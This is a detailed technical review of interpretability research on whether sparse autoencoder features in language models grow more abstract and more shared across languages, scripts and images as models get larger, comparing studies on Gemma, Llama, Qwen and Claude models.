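Models of one family share a developer, an architecture and much of their training text, so comparing them removes many differences unrelated to size. But the features also depend on how the SAEs were trained, so a fair comparison has to match the SAEs' training data, dictionary size, L0, sparsity rule and other training settings, as well as the relative depth of the layers.

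Relative depth matters because overlap varies between the layers of a single model. In a later study of Gemma-3-27B, Karne found that overlap between texts with the same meaning peaked at 0.57 in the lower middle of the model, compared with an average of 0.39 over all layers.

The Gemma 3 dictionaries come closest to meeting these conditions. McDougall and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and sparsity rule for all five models, and the four layers with the widest choice of dictionaries lie about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. The training loss penalizes departures from a target L0 and features that fire very often. With a strong version of the frequency penalty, no feature fired on more than 10% of tokens. This helps here because a feature that fires on almost everything makes unrelated texts look alike.

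The match isn't exact. McDougall and colleagues list a target L0 of 50 for these layers, but the download page *gemma scope 2 4b it* defines "medium" L0 as 30 to 60, so one medium dictionary could activate twice as many features as another. The models may also differ in how well they handle a given language, which matters a great deal for a test in Serbian.

### One sentence in two alphabets

Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* is the most direct test of the effect of model size. Each of its 30 groups of short sentences contains an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian alphabets. The two alphabets share no tokens in Gemma's tokenizer, so any overlap in features between them has to come from what the model does with the tokens. Karne compared the features active on each sentence's last token in three or four layers of each model, and averaged the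 overlap over the layers. All the dictionaries had the same size and a medium L0.

| Gemma 3 model | Same sentence in both alphabets | Unrelated sentences, one in each alphabet | Gap | Sentence and paraphrase, one in each alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
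| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The gap in overlap between identical and unrelated sentences grows by 0.36 from the smallest model to the largest. The falling baseline accounts for 0.21 of this and the rising overlap of identical sentences for 0.15. Up to 4 billion parameters, most of the growth comes from the falling baseline, but from 4 to 27 billion, about two-thirds comes from the rising overlap of identical sentences.

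Comparing paraphrases within and across the two Serbian alphabets tests the effect of the alphabet without using unrelated sentences. Within one alphabet, a sentence and its paraphrase overlap by about 0.61 in the smallest model and 0.50 in the largest. Across the two alphabets, the figures are 0.49 and 0.47. Changing the alphabet as well as the wording lowers overlap by a further 0.12 in the smallest model but by only 0.03 in the largest. This supports Karne's conclusion that the alphabet matters less in larger models.

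Wording, however, matters more in the larger models. When the alphabet already differs, also changing the wording lowers the score by about 0.01 in the smallest model and 0.18 in the largest. Karne suspects that the two effects cancel out, which would explain the flat last column of the table. Karne also reports that, averaged over all five models, changing the alphabet disturbs the features less than paraphrasing does. But the opposite is true in the 270-million-parameter model, and the two are about equal at 1 billion.

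This weakens the result as evidence of abstraction, since a feature that fires on a word in both alphabets may track the word rather than its meaning. Paraphrase is a harder test, and the larger models show no more raw overlap there. But paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing, and Karne suggests that larger models have finer features that pick up small differences smaller models miss. If so, the drop within one alphabet would reflect a more precise grasp of meaning, but we can't tell from overlap figures whether this is the case or the features are just more tied to particular words.

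### Why might unrelated sentences have less in common?

One likely reason is that the small models are poor at Serbian. If a model can identify a text as Serbian but extract little of its meaning, any two Serbian sentences will activate similar features. The English sentences help check this. The table, calculated from Karne's results, shows how much more a sentence overlaps with its paraphrase than with an unrelated sentence in the same language and alphabet.

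| Gemma 3 model | English | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1 billion | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 4 billion | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 27 billion | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The gap hardly changes in English over a hundredfold increase in model size, but in Serbian it grows until it reaches the English level. Much of the apparent gain in abstraction could therefore come from the larger models being better at a language that the smaller ones handle badly.

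The English result depends on the choice of measure. Paraphrases overlap 1.8 times as much as unrelated English sentences in the smallest model and 2.5 times as much in the largest. But as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect overlap of 1, the English gap shrinks from 0.43 to 0.35. The Serbian gaps grow on all three measures.

Poor Serbian can't be the whole explanation for the falling baseline, because the overlap between unrelated English sentences also falls in larger models, from 0.35 to 0.19. When one unrelated sentence is in Serbian and the other in English, the overlap falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Larger models may really tell sentences apart in more detail, or the differences may come from the dictionaries.

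Suppose 20 features fire at the end of almost any short sentence. If each sentence activates 30 features, two unrelated sentences share 20 of the 40 features active in either, an overlap of 0.50. If each activates 60, they share 20 of 100, an overlap of 0.20. Both 30 and 60 count as medium L0. Nothing suggests that L0 doubled with model size, but Karne gives only the L0 setting, not the number of features the sentences activated in each model.

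The cutoff for counting a feature as active may also matter. Karne used an activation strength of 0.1 for every model. But McDougall and colleagues scaled the activations to a common length during training and then converted the finished dictionaries back to each model's own units, so 0.1 can be a larger share of a typical activation in one model than in another. Keeping the same number of strongest features for each sentence would remove both problems.

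With only 30 sentences, chance also affects the results. Karne also compared each of the 30 paraphrases with its version in the other alphabet, which should give about the same overlap as the originals. In the smallest model the overlap was 0.55 instead of 0.50, so the rise to 0.65 in the largest model is 0.10 with the paraphrases rather than 0.15. The choice of dictionary has an effect of similar size. In the later study, Karne used 300 other sentences, a smaller dictionary and a lower L0, and found an overlap of 0.73 for the same kind of comparison in the 27-billion-parameter model.

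The trend is most convincing between 4 and 27 billion parameters. In that range, the models separate Serbian sentences almost as well as English ones, and the baseline moves by only 0.04, yet the score for identical sentences in the two alphabets rises from 0.57 to 0.65. This is probably a modest but real gain in independence from the alphabet, though the evidence covers only one language and one model family.

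### Counting features for single words

Another approach is to count features that are plainly not abstract. If larger models had far fewer features tied to one word, they might have more room for features that follow a meaning. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for such features by examining the 20 tokens that activate each feature most. A feature counts as single-token if it meets three conditions:

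- Its second-strongest activation is at least 30% weaker than its strongest.
- At least 60% of the 20 tokens are forms of the same word.
- That word is complete and not a fragment.

One such feature in GPT-2 small fires on "Manhattan" with different capitalization. Another fires on "follow", "follows" and "following".

| Model | Parameters | Single-token features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 1.48% |
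| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 0.47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 0.14% |

Cho and colleagues say they calculate these percentages by dividing the number of single-token features by the dictionary size of one layer. For GPT-2 small, they divide 364 features from all 12 layers by 24,576. Those 364 features are only 0.12% of all the features in the 12 dictionaries. The Gemma-2-2B figure doesn't seem to follow the same rule, because the first layer alone has 0.50%, more than the whole model's 0.47%. At least one of those two percentages must come from a different count, so the size of the drop between the Gemma models is uncertain.

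Even so, only the two Gemma models allow a clean comparison. They share a tokenizer, and Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries for every layer of both with the same method. All the Gemma dictionaries in this comparison have 16,384 features. GPT-2 small has a different developer, tokenizer and type of SAE. Its dictionaries also have 32 times as many features as its activations have dimensions, compared with about seven and five times for the two Gemma models. In GPT-2 small, reducing the dictionary to an eighth of its size lowered the share of single-token features from 1.48% to 0.8%. Some of the drop between GPT-2 and Gemma could therefore come from the dictionaries.

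A second method is a poor way to measure how common single-token features are, though with it their decline in the larger Gemma model almost disappears. It compares each feature's direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and, in each layer, selects the features whose best match stands out most from the next best. This gives 2,626 features in Gemma-2-2B and 3,759 in Gemma-2-9B, or 0.62% and 0.55% of all features. Because it selects at most about 1% of the features in any layer, however many single-token features the layer has, it can neither confirm nor rule out the larger decline.

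By the first method, the share of single-token features differs much more between SAE collections than between the two Gemma models. It is 46 times as high in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of nearly the same size, but differs only about threefold between the Gemma models. The Llama dictionaries were trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU, which changes the pattern of activations that the first method relies on. By the second method, 0.27% of features in the Llama dictionaries are single-token, about half the share in Gemma-2-9B. Much of the 46-fold gap therefore seems to come from the counting method. A comparison of a small Gemma model with a large Llama model could easily give the false impression that single-token features disappear as models grow.

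A decline in word features would not necessarily mean that features become more abstract. Cho and colleagues also fitted trends for other kinds of feature in GPT-2 small and the two Gemma 2 models. Features that they class as concepts became rarer too, falling to about half for every tenfold increase in model size, while single-token features fell to about a third. They stress that three models are too few to establish a formula. If the fit is roughly right, though, concept features aren't replacing word features in these dictionaries.

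### What happens when a word feature is missing?

Cho and colleagues also used the second detection method to test whether the models' predictions depend on these features. They subtracted a feature's contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the model's score for the corresponding word as the next token. They tested 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE collection. In 178 of those layers, removing single-token features lowered the score significantly more than removing other features of similar strength.

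The effect was significant in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. The larger model therefore still uses features for particular words. Removing one of these features in a late layer mainly changed the output directly. Removing one in an early layer affected the output less but disturbed more of what the following layers computed.

How much a feature matters also depends on the dictionary. After removing a feature, the researchers estimated from the remaining activation how highly the model still ranked the word. In the Gemma 2 dictionaries, 62% to 71% of words kept a rank no worse than about twice the original. In the dictionaries for Llama and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, 96% to 98% did, probably because other features there carry the same information. The figure for Google's dictionaries on Gemma-3-1B was 91%, so the results don't divide cleanly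 by collection.

Comparisons on a single model are more informative. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, two SAE dictionaries both have a feature for "al", as in "et al." Removing that feature lowers the word's score by 0.38 in Google's dictionary and by 2.72 in the other. Because the model is the same, the difference must come from how each SAE divides up the activation. The two dictionaries agreed much better on terms from code and mathematics than on common function words.

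Cho and colleagues checked whether the rule for choosing active features explains such differences. Features from a variant of TopK mattered more than JumpReLU features in one comparison, but JumpReLU features mattered more than TopK ones in another that matched dictionary size and other settings more closely. Cho and colleagues conclude that something else in the training recipe is probably the cause. A study of model size therefore can't rule out such differences just by choosing dictionaries that use the same rule.

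### Similar features in models of different sizes

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) asked how closely the features of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B correspond. They ran the same text through both models and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own, using each feature only once. They then compared the two sets of paired features in two ways.

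The first, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), reduces each set of features to the main directions in which they vary. It then finds the weighted combination of directions in one model that correlates most strongly with a combination in the other, repeats this for further combinations, and averages the correlations. The second, representational similarity analysis (RSA), calculates the distance between every two features within each model, then measures the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The correlation is high if pairs of features that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

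SVCCA scores peaked at 0.73 when layer 14 of the smaller model was compared with layer 19 of the larger, both near the middle. Early layers scored around 0.35. Randomly paired features scored less than 0.04, so the match is far better than chance. RSA scores peaked in the same region but reached only 0.22. SVCCA can rotate and stretch each space to fit the other, while RSA directly compares the distances within each space. The two models therefore seem to represent related information in the middle layers but arrange it differently.

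Son and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools developed on the smaller model could work unchanged on the larger one. But an RSA of 0.22 is a reason to be cautious about tools that depend on distances between features.

Neither measure shows which model has the more abstract features, because swapping the models would give the same score. Two models with features only for individual words would match almost perfectly if the words were the same. If the larger model had a concept feature for "bank", "lender" and "credit union", the pairing might match it with a feature for "bank" alone, since the two often fire together. An average over thousands of pairs would hide the difference. To look for a gain in abstraction, one would have to test what the larger model's features respond to when they have only a poor match in the smaller model.

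*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* comes closer to testing abstraction. It compares GPT-2 small with Gemma-2-9B, which is about 70 times as large, on 688 short texts. Most of the texts express the same content in three forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". For each topic and form, the paper identifies specialist features that fire on those texts and rarely on other topics. If the specialists followed meaning, different forms of a topic should share them, but their average overlap was 0.15 in GPT-2 small and 0.18 in Gemma-2-9B. About a third of the pairs of forms had no specialists in common in either model. The specialists mostly followed form in both models, and were hardly more abstract in the larger one.

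Two measures from the same comparison give opposite results, and the two models' dictionaries differ too much in sparsity for either to show an effect of model size. Different forms of a topic shared 19% of their 20 most active features in GPT-2 small and 60% in Gemma-2-9B. But a text activated about 1% of the features in GPT-2's dictionaries and between 7% and 38% in Gemma's, and with so many active features, texts on different topics also look alike. Their cosine similarity, calculated from the strengths of all features, was 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.70 in Gemma. Texts on the same topic scored 0.50 and 0.83, so the gap between same-topic and different-topic texts was 0.36 in GPT-2 and 0.13 in Gemma.

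### One dictionary for several models

All these comparisons use a separate dictionary for each model, so they can't show whether a particular feature is more abstract in a larger model. A shared dictionary would make that possible. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one for four models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters.

Each model has its own encoder and its own set of directions, but a given feature number, such as 500, is meant to stand for the same thing in all of them. For each stretch of text, the method rescales the feature strengths from the four encoders so that no model dominates, adds them up, and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. In half of the training steps, it selects features using the strengths from one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works with a single model later. The loss rewards features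 that rebuild each model's activations, both from its own strengths and from those of the other models.

The shared dictionary captured 96.6% as much variation as the separate ones did on average. When features were selected for each model separately, 59 out of 128 were the same in all four models on an average token. The strengths of a shared feature in different models correlated 1.8 times as strongly as those of features matched after separate training. Descriptions written for one model usually worked for the others too. The features' roles were less similar, with correlations between models of 0.52 for scores of how a feature relates to the input and 0.48 for scores of how it affects the output.

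If someone trained such a dictionary on all five sizes of Gemma 3, they could check in which models a given feature fires on both the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence. They would use the same dictionary size, number of active features and random seed for every model. They would have to select features separately for each model, since selecting them jointly makes the models agree by construction.

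The drawback is that training favors concepts the models share. A concept that only the largest model represents would help reconstruct the activations of just one model out of five, so the dictionary might leave it out, and the most abstract concepts could be among those missing. Ognev and colleagues can also attach a new model to a finished dictionary by training only an encoder and directions for that model. The problem would be worse for a larger model attached this way, because the dictionary couldn't gain any features. One Qwen model with 2 billion parameters still reached 97% of the reconstruction of its own separate SAE when attached, but it isn't much larger than the original four.

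It is unknown whether the method works across a wide range of model sizes. Ognev and colleagues trained it on English text and on layers about 85% of the way through the models, and they say that larger models and other languages remain untested. Also training a separate SAE for each model size would help catch concepts that the shared dictionary misses. If the shared dictionary performed increasingly worse than the separate SAEs as the models grew, it would be leaving out something that the larger models represent and the smaller ones don't.

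## Do larger models share more features across languages?

The best-known evidence that features become more abstract with size comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The post reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does.

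### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the measurement in more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics so that they had each one in English, French and Chinese. For every layer and every pair of languages, they recorded which features fired anywhere in each version of a paragraph and calculated the overlap between the two versions. As a baseline, they did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

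The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features across all layers.

Features in the first and last layers mostly depended on the language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, and the difference was especially large between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese. One would expect this if the larger model relied less on spelling. English and French share many words and word fragments, so even features for particular strings of letters can raise their overlap, but such features add little overlap between French and Chinese.

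Lindsey and colleagues conclude that multilingual features make up a larger fraction of a model's representations as models get larger. However, they compare only two models, and the section on multilingual features doesn't give the smaller model's size, its training data or the number of features in its dictionary. Anthropic hasn't published the size of the larger model, Haiku, either.

Each of these could affect the result. If the smaller model was trained on little Chinese text, it may share few features because it handles Chinese poorly, as the smallest Gemma models seemed to do with Serbian. The dictionaries could make Haiku's lead look larger or smaller than it is. In Gemma, a larger dictionary lowered overlap, so if Haiku had the larger dictionary, the comparison may understate its lead.

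It is also unclear whether "more than twice" refers to overlap before or after subtracting the baseline. In an invented example, translations overlap by 0.10 in the smaller model and 0.22 in Haiku, while unrelated paragraphs overlap by 0.05 and 0.15. The raw overlap more than doubles, but the part due to meaning rises only from 0.05 to 0.07.

Paragraph length matters too. Anthropic's comparison of first and last sentences, described earlier, suggests that translations overlap more in longer texts because the model interprets text better with more context, not because stray features pile up. A model that uses context better would then have more overlap on the same paragraphs, which could explain some of Haiku's lead. This would be a real difference between the models, but it might not show up on single sentences like those in the Gemma experiments.

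### Five models on the same math problems

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) studied five open models on 250 grade-school math problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Each model attempted every problem separately in each language. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems it got right in all six languages and trained SAEs on its activations while it reasoned.

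The SAEs used TopK with 128 active features, and their dictionaries had four times as many features as the activations had dimensions. To compare two languages, the researchers matched tokens by their distance from the end of the reasoning and counted how many of the 128 active features each pair shared.

| Model | Parameters | Problems kept | Active features in common, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
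| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 151 | 11–62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 202 | 13–51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 60 | 4–6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 137 | 87–96% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 63 | 1–17% |

Models of about the same size gave very different results, which led Bogdanov and Huang to suggest that architecture matters more than scale. Only the two Qwen models allow a comparison of sizes within a family, and the larger one does not consistently share more features across languages. About 70% of the way through the layers, it shares slightly more (24% against 18%), but near the end it shares fewer (51% against 62%). The comparison is limited because the larger model has only 2.4 times as many parameters.

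The differences between families may have little to do with architecture. The models also differ in training data and tokenizer, and there is only one model each from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. The SAEs were also trained on very unequal amounts of data. Dividing the training activations by the number of layers and features gives about four activations per feature for Llama, five for Phi, 12 for Gemma and more than 30 for the Qwen models. Llama and Phi, which had the least data per feature, also shared the fewest features. All of these figures are far below the 1,200 or more distinct activations per feature that Koriagin and colleagues found useful for Llama 3.1.

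Gemma's 90% is not good evidence of shared meaning either. Bogdanov and Huang note that Gemma shares about 90% of its active features whatever the problem, so unrelated problems would share nearly as many. The overlap may be high partly because they trained the SAEs on rescaled activations, in which every coordinate averages zero, but used the original activations in the main experiment on shared features. If a model's original activations have a large average, that average could switch on many of the same features for every text.

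In all the models, the most consistently shared features tended to concern the structure of the answer. Some fired on punctuation at the end of a sentence and others on the verb that introduces the result. A feature for "the answer is" in six languages is abstract in that it doesn't depend on particular words, but we can infer little from it about whether the model represents the mathematics the same way in each language.

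The SAE's training objective also affects the result. Bogdanov and Huang trained a second set of SAEs with an extra loss term that rewards similar features for the same problem. In one layer of the smaller Qwen model, this raised the share of common features from 15% to 40%, though the model was unchanged.

These percentages can't be set directly against Anthropic's, partly because they aren't Jaccard similarities. If both texts have exactly 128 active features and a share $s$ of them is common to both, the overlap is

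$$J = \frac{128s}{128 + 128 - 128s} = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

A figure of 90% corresponds to an overlap of 0.82, and 50% to 0.33. The studies still differ in other ways after this conversion. Anthropic compared whole paragraphs that were translations of each other, while Bogdanov and Huang compared single tokens from solutions that the model wrote independently in each language. Two correct solutions can differ in their steps and the order of those steps, so tokens at the same distance from the end may be about different things.

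Karne also found less overlap in a Llama model than in a Gemma model, but the difference was much smaller. When the same Serbian sentence was written in two alphabets, the average feature overlap was 0.73 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the models from that of their dictionaries, which differ in size and training method.

### Training data and training time

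Changing one aspect of training at a time gives clearer evidence. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the data, with the rest split equally among the other four languages. They also trained one model without any English.

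For each feature, they measured how evenly its activations were spread over the languages. If $p_l$ is the share of the activating texts that are in language $l$, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_l p_l \log p_l$$

A feature scores 0 if it fires in only one language, 0.43 if it fires equally often in two, and 1 if it fires equally often in all five. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell toward the end. This pattern appeared with every share of English in the training data, and the score peaked in the same middle layers in the model trained without English. A model therefore doesn't need a dominant language to develop shared features.

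The pattern was missing in models with only four layers, whose scores were similar throughout. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that a model must reach a minimum size for the pattern to appear. But the four-layer models differed in more than size. They had about 68 million parameters instead of 178 million, and they were trained on translated children's stories instead of web text. Depth may also matter more than the number of parameters, because a four-layer model has few layers between those that process the input words and those that choose the next one.

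Harrasse and colleagues also report that, among a small group of very common features that they assign to particular languages, overlap with English rises from 77% to 84% as the share of English grows. These figures are hard to interpret because a feature counts as French only if at least half of the texts that activate it are French. Taken literally, this definition allows a feature to belong to both French and English only if exactly half of its texts are in each language.

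Training time has a clearer effect. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared versions of BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model with about a billion parameters, saved after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several models or versions of a model. This let them follow the same feature through training.

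To find the features that matter for grammar, the researchers used pairs of sentences, one in which the verb agreed with its subject and one in which it did not. They estimated how much each feature helped the model prefer the correct verb, and compared the ten most helpful features in each language. The overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens, but was clearly higher by 341 billion. The model's accuracy on the task was about the same at 55 and 341 billion tokens, so shared features continued to develop after accuracy had leveled off.

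Early in training, some features worked in only one language. After 6 billion tokens, the model had a feature for the main verb of an English sentence. Later it relied more on features that work in several languages. Even at the end, Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those that Hindi did share were for punctuation and parentheses. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that languages share features more easily when they have the same alphabet and similar rules of agreement.

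BLOOM had the same number of parameters throughout training, so size can't explain this increase in overlap. The result complicates comparisons within a model family because developers often train larger models on more text. Google did so with most of the Gemma 3 models, including those with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. More sharing in the largest of them could therefore come from longer training, size, or both.

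### Do models use the shared features?

Overlap shows only that the same features are active, and a model might not use them for anything. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing features. They trained linear probes on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3 and Aya-23, to detect grammatical properties such as past tense, plural number or feminine gender in up to 23 languages. They then estimated which 32 SAE features most influenced each probe.

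For a given property, languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Features for different properties overlapped by only about 14% on average, so most of the sharing wasn't due to features that are active for all kinds of grammar.

Removing the features that mattered in at least two languages lowered the probes' performance for Llama to 61%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 67%. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had selected features that influence the probes. But this quarter accounted for most of the drop, so a small group of widely shared features carries much of the grammatical information that the probes use.

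The probes aren't part of the model, so their failure doesn't prove that the model needs these features to write grammatical text. Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the features while the model was translating and report that this altered its output in a targeted way. Their results were similar for Llama, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya, which was designed for 23 languages. Like the experiments that varied the share of English, this suggests that shared features don't require balanced training data.

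Bogdanov and Huang exchanged features instead of removing them. They took the strengths of the shared features from a solution in one language, put them into the solution in another, and measured how much the model's next prediction changed. If a feature plays the same role in both languages, the exchange should change the prediction little. In 86% of their tests, strengths from a solution to the same problem changed the prediction less than strengths from a solution to a different problem. In Gemma, however, the ordinary SAE's features were about equally disruptive in both cases, which again suggests that many of its shared features aren't about the problem.

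In the second set of SAEs, more overlap between languages didn't always make features more interchangeable. The extra loss term made Gemma's activations more similar across languages, but exchanging features became more disruptive in all 16 layers. In the two Qwen models, the term made exchanging features less disruptive in all 25 layers.

### Features tied to a language or script

Even a model that shares many features across languages has to produce its answer in a particular language. Harrasse and colleagues found a few features in the late layers that fire on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. When they set these to zero and added the corresponding features of another language, words in the new language became much more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually took further changes.

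The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English is a default, so the model needs fewer features to select it. Lindsey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Haiku from a task about opposites. The shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on the French or Chinese word, which depended more on additional features for its own language.

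This does not mean that the model translates everything into English first. According to Harrasse and colleagues, earlier work by Chris Wendler and colleagues found that middle layers predict English words before words in the target language. Lindsey and colleagues think this finding is compatible with shared features if the middle layers hold a multilingual representation that is closest to English output. The model trained without English supports this view because it developed the same pattern of sharing.

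Features can also depend on the script. Karne cites a 2026 study by Aastha Verma and colleagues in which writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script activated a largely different set of features. But such text is rare in training data, so it differed in familiarity as well as script. People regularly write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, which may be why the two versions shared so many features.

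### Do the labels hold in other languages?

In Gemma-3-27B, the feature overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases was 0.39, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. This doesn't show that any one feature does what its label suggests, so Karne selected features that fired on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase, and checked whether they also fired on the same content in Serbian.

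The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, and a language model sorted them by whether they described content. In the earliest of the four layers tested, features with content labels accounted for 1,072 of the 4,777 cases in which a feature fired on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence. In the last layer, the figure was 1,392 of 2,880. Much of the overlap between the two languages therefore came from features whose labels describe something other than a topic or meaning, such as formatting or particular tokens.

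For the features with content labels, Karne measured the miss rate, which is how often a feature failed to activate on another version of a sentence when it should have. About a quarter of the way through the model, the features missed 15% of English paraphrases and 21% of Serbian versions. Near the end, they missed 7% of English paraphrases but 30% of Serbian versions, about four times as many. They failed to activate on unrelated sentences 77% to 96% of the time, so they still responded to the content in Serbian, but much less reliably than in English.

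One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. A user could not tell this from the label. Miss rates were lowest for English, followed by Russian, Latin-script Serbian and Cyrillic Serbian. Karne points out that this is probably also their order in training data, from most to least common. English accounts for at least 40% of pages in a large public collection of web text, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%.

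The fourfold difference probably overstates the problem. Karne selected features that fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, so another version in English or Russian is close to a sentence the feature had already fired on, an advantage Serbian lacked. Karne also found in a manual check that many of the sentences did not contain the labeled concept, so some of the misses are errors in the label. The test covered only the last token, so a feature counted as not firing could have fired earlier in the sentence.

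None of these problems affects one Serbian alphabet more than the other. Near the end of the model, the features missed 26% of sentences in Latin letters and 35% in Cyrillic, although the words were identical. In the earliest layer tested, the two rates were almost the same.

### The same tests in smaller Gemma models

Karne repeated both tests on the Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters, using the same sentences and 16,384 features for every model. Features for texts with the same meaning overlapped well above the baseline at all three sizes. Karne reports that the general pattern stayed the same but doesn't claim that overlap grew with size.

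The baselines for unrelated sentences were nearly identical in the three models. This casts doubt on part of Karne's smaller experiment, in which the overlap between unrelated Serbian sentences in the two alphabets fell from 0.32 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.21 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger study included the same comparison as one of its baselines, but used ten times as many sentences and a different dictionary. The earlier fall may have come from the choice of sentences or dictionaries rather than model size.

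The miss rates change with size. The table gives the average for Serbian in both alphabets, with the rate for English paraphrases in parentheses. All the labels come from the same language model, Gemini Flash Lite, so the figures for the largest model differ slightly from those above.

| Position in the model | 1 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25% | 14% (9%) | 23% (16%) | 20% (14%) |
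| About 50% | 36% (15%) | 20% (12%) | 22% (10%) |
| About 65% | 37% (7%) | 26% (9%) | 22% (8%) |
| About 85% | 54% (6%) | 33% (10%) | 26% (8%) |

From the middle of the model onward, features miss Serbian much less often in the two larger models. At the deepest layer tested, the gap between Serbian and English is 48 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model, 23 in the 12-billion model and 18 in the 27-billion model. Most of the improvement comes between 1 and 12 billion parameters. The improvement from 12 to 27 billion is small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, and there is none halfway through the model.

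This is the best evidence from public models that content features carry over better to another language as models grow. But the features are no more consistently reliable on English paraphrases in the largest model than in the smallest, so they haven't generally become less dependent on wording. As with overlap, the gain is in a language that the smallest model probably handles badly. The fixed dictionary size may also contribute to the gain if it leaves the larger models with broader features, which are less likely to miss a translation.

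The difference between the alphabets stayed about the same as models grew. At the deepest layer tested, features missed Cyrillic more often than Latin letters by 9 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model, 9 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 8 in the largest. In Karne's smaller experiment, however, feature overlap between the two alphabets rose with model size. Evidently, a larger model can share more features between two scripts overall even though its content features remain less reliable in the rarer one.

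## Do larger models share more features between text and images?

A photograph of a bridge and a sentence about one share no letters, words or grammar, so a feature that fires on both depends even less on surface form than one that fires on a sentence and its translation. Several studies have found such features in models that accept images, but most look at a single model, and they count shared features in different ways. The closest thing to a test of model size compares two Gemma 2 models and shows no clear increase in feature sharing.

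### How an image enters a language model

A language model can process an image once another network has turned it into lists of numbers. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a simple system of this kind using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the language model. An image encoder, CLIP, divides the picture into 256 patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A projector, here a single trained matrix, converts each list to the length of a Gemma embedding. These 256 image tokens go in front of the user's question, and every layer processes image and text tokens in the same way.

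Each image patch has its own activation in the residual stream, and an SAE can break that activation down into features, as it does for a word. Text and images share a "dog" feature if it fires both on the word "dog" and on a patch that shows a dog. If the feature fires on the question that follows the image, that is much weaker evidence of sharing, since the question may mention a dog.

### Text features that fire on photographs

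Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet only on text, yet they show that their four simple example features also fire on matching images. These features respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions such as the Eiffel Tower, and transport infrastructure, which in text includes trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

This result is more convincing because the SAE was trained only on text. Training on both text and images can adjust a feature to fit both. Here the feature was learned from text, so Claude itself must represent the picture similarly enough to activate it. But four hand-picked examples aren't enough to estimate what share of Claude's features fire on images, or how much of an image the text features capture.

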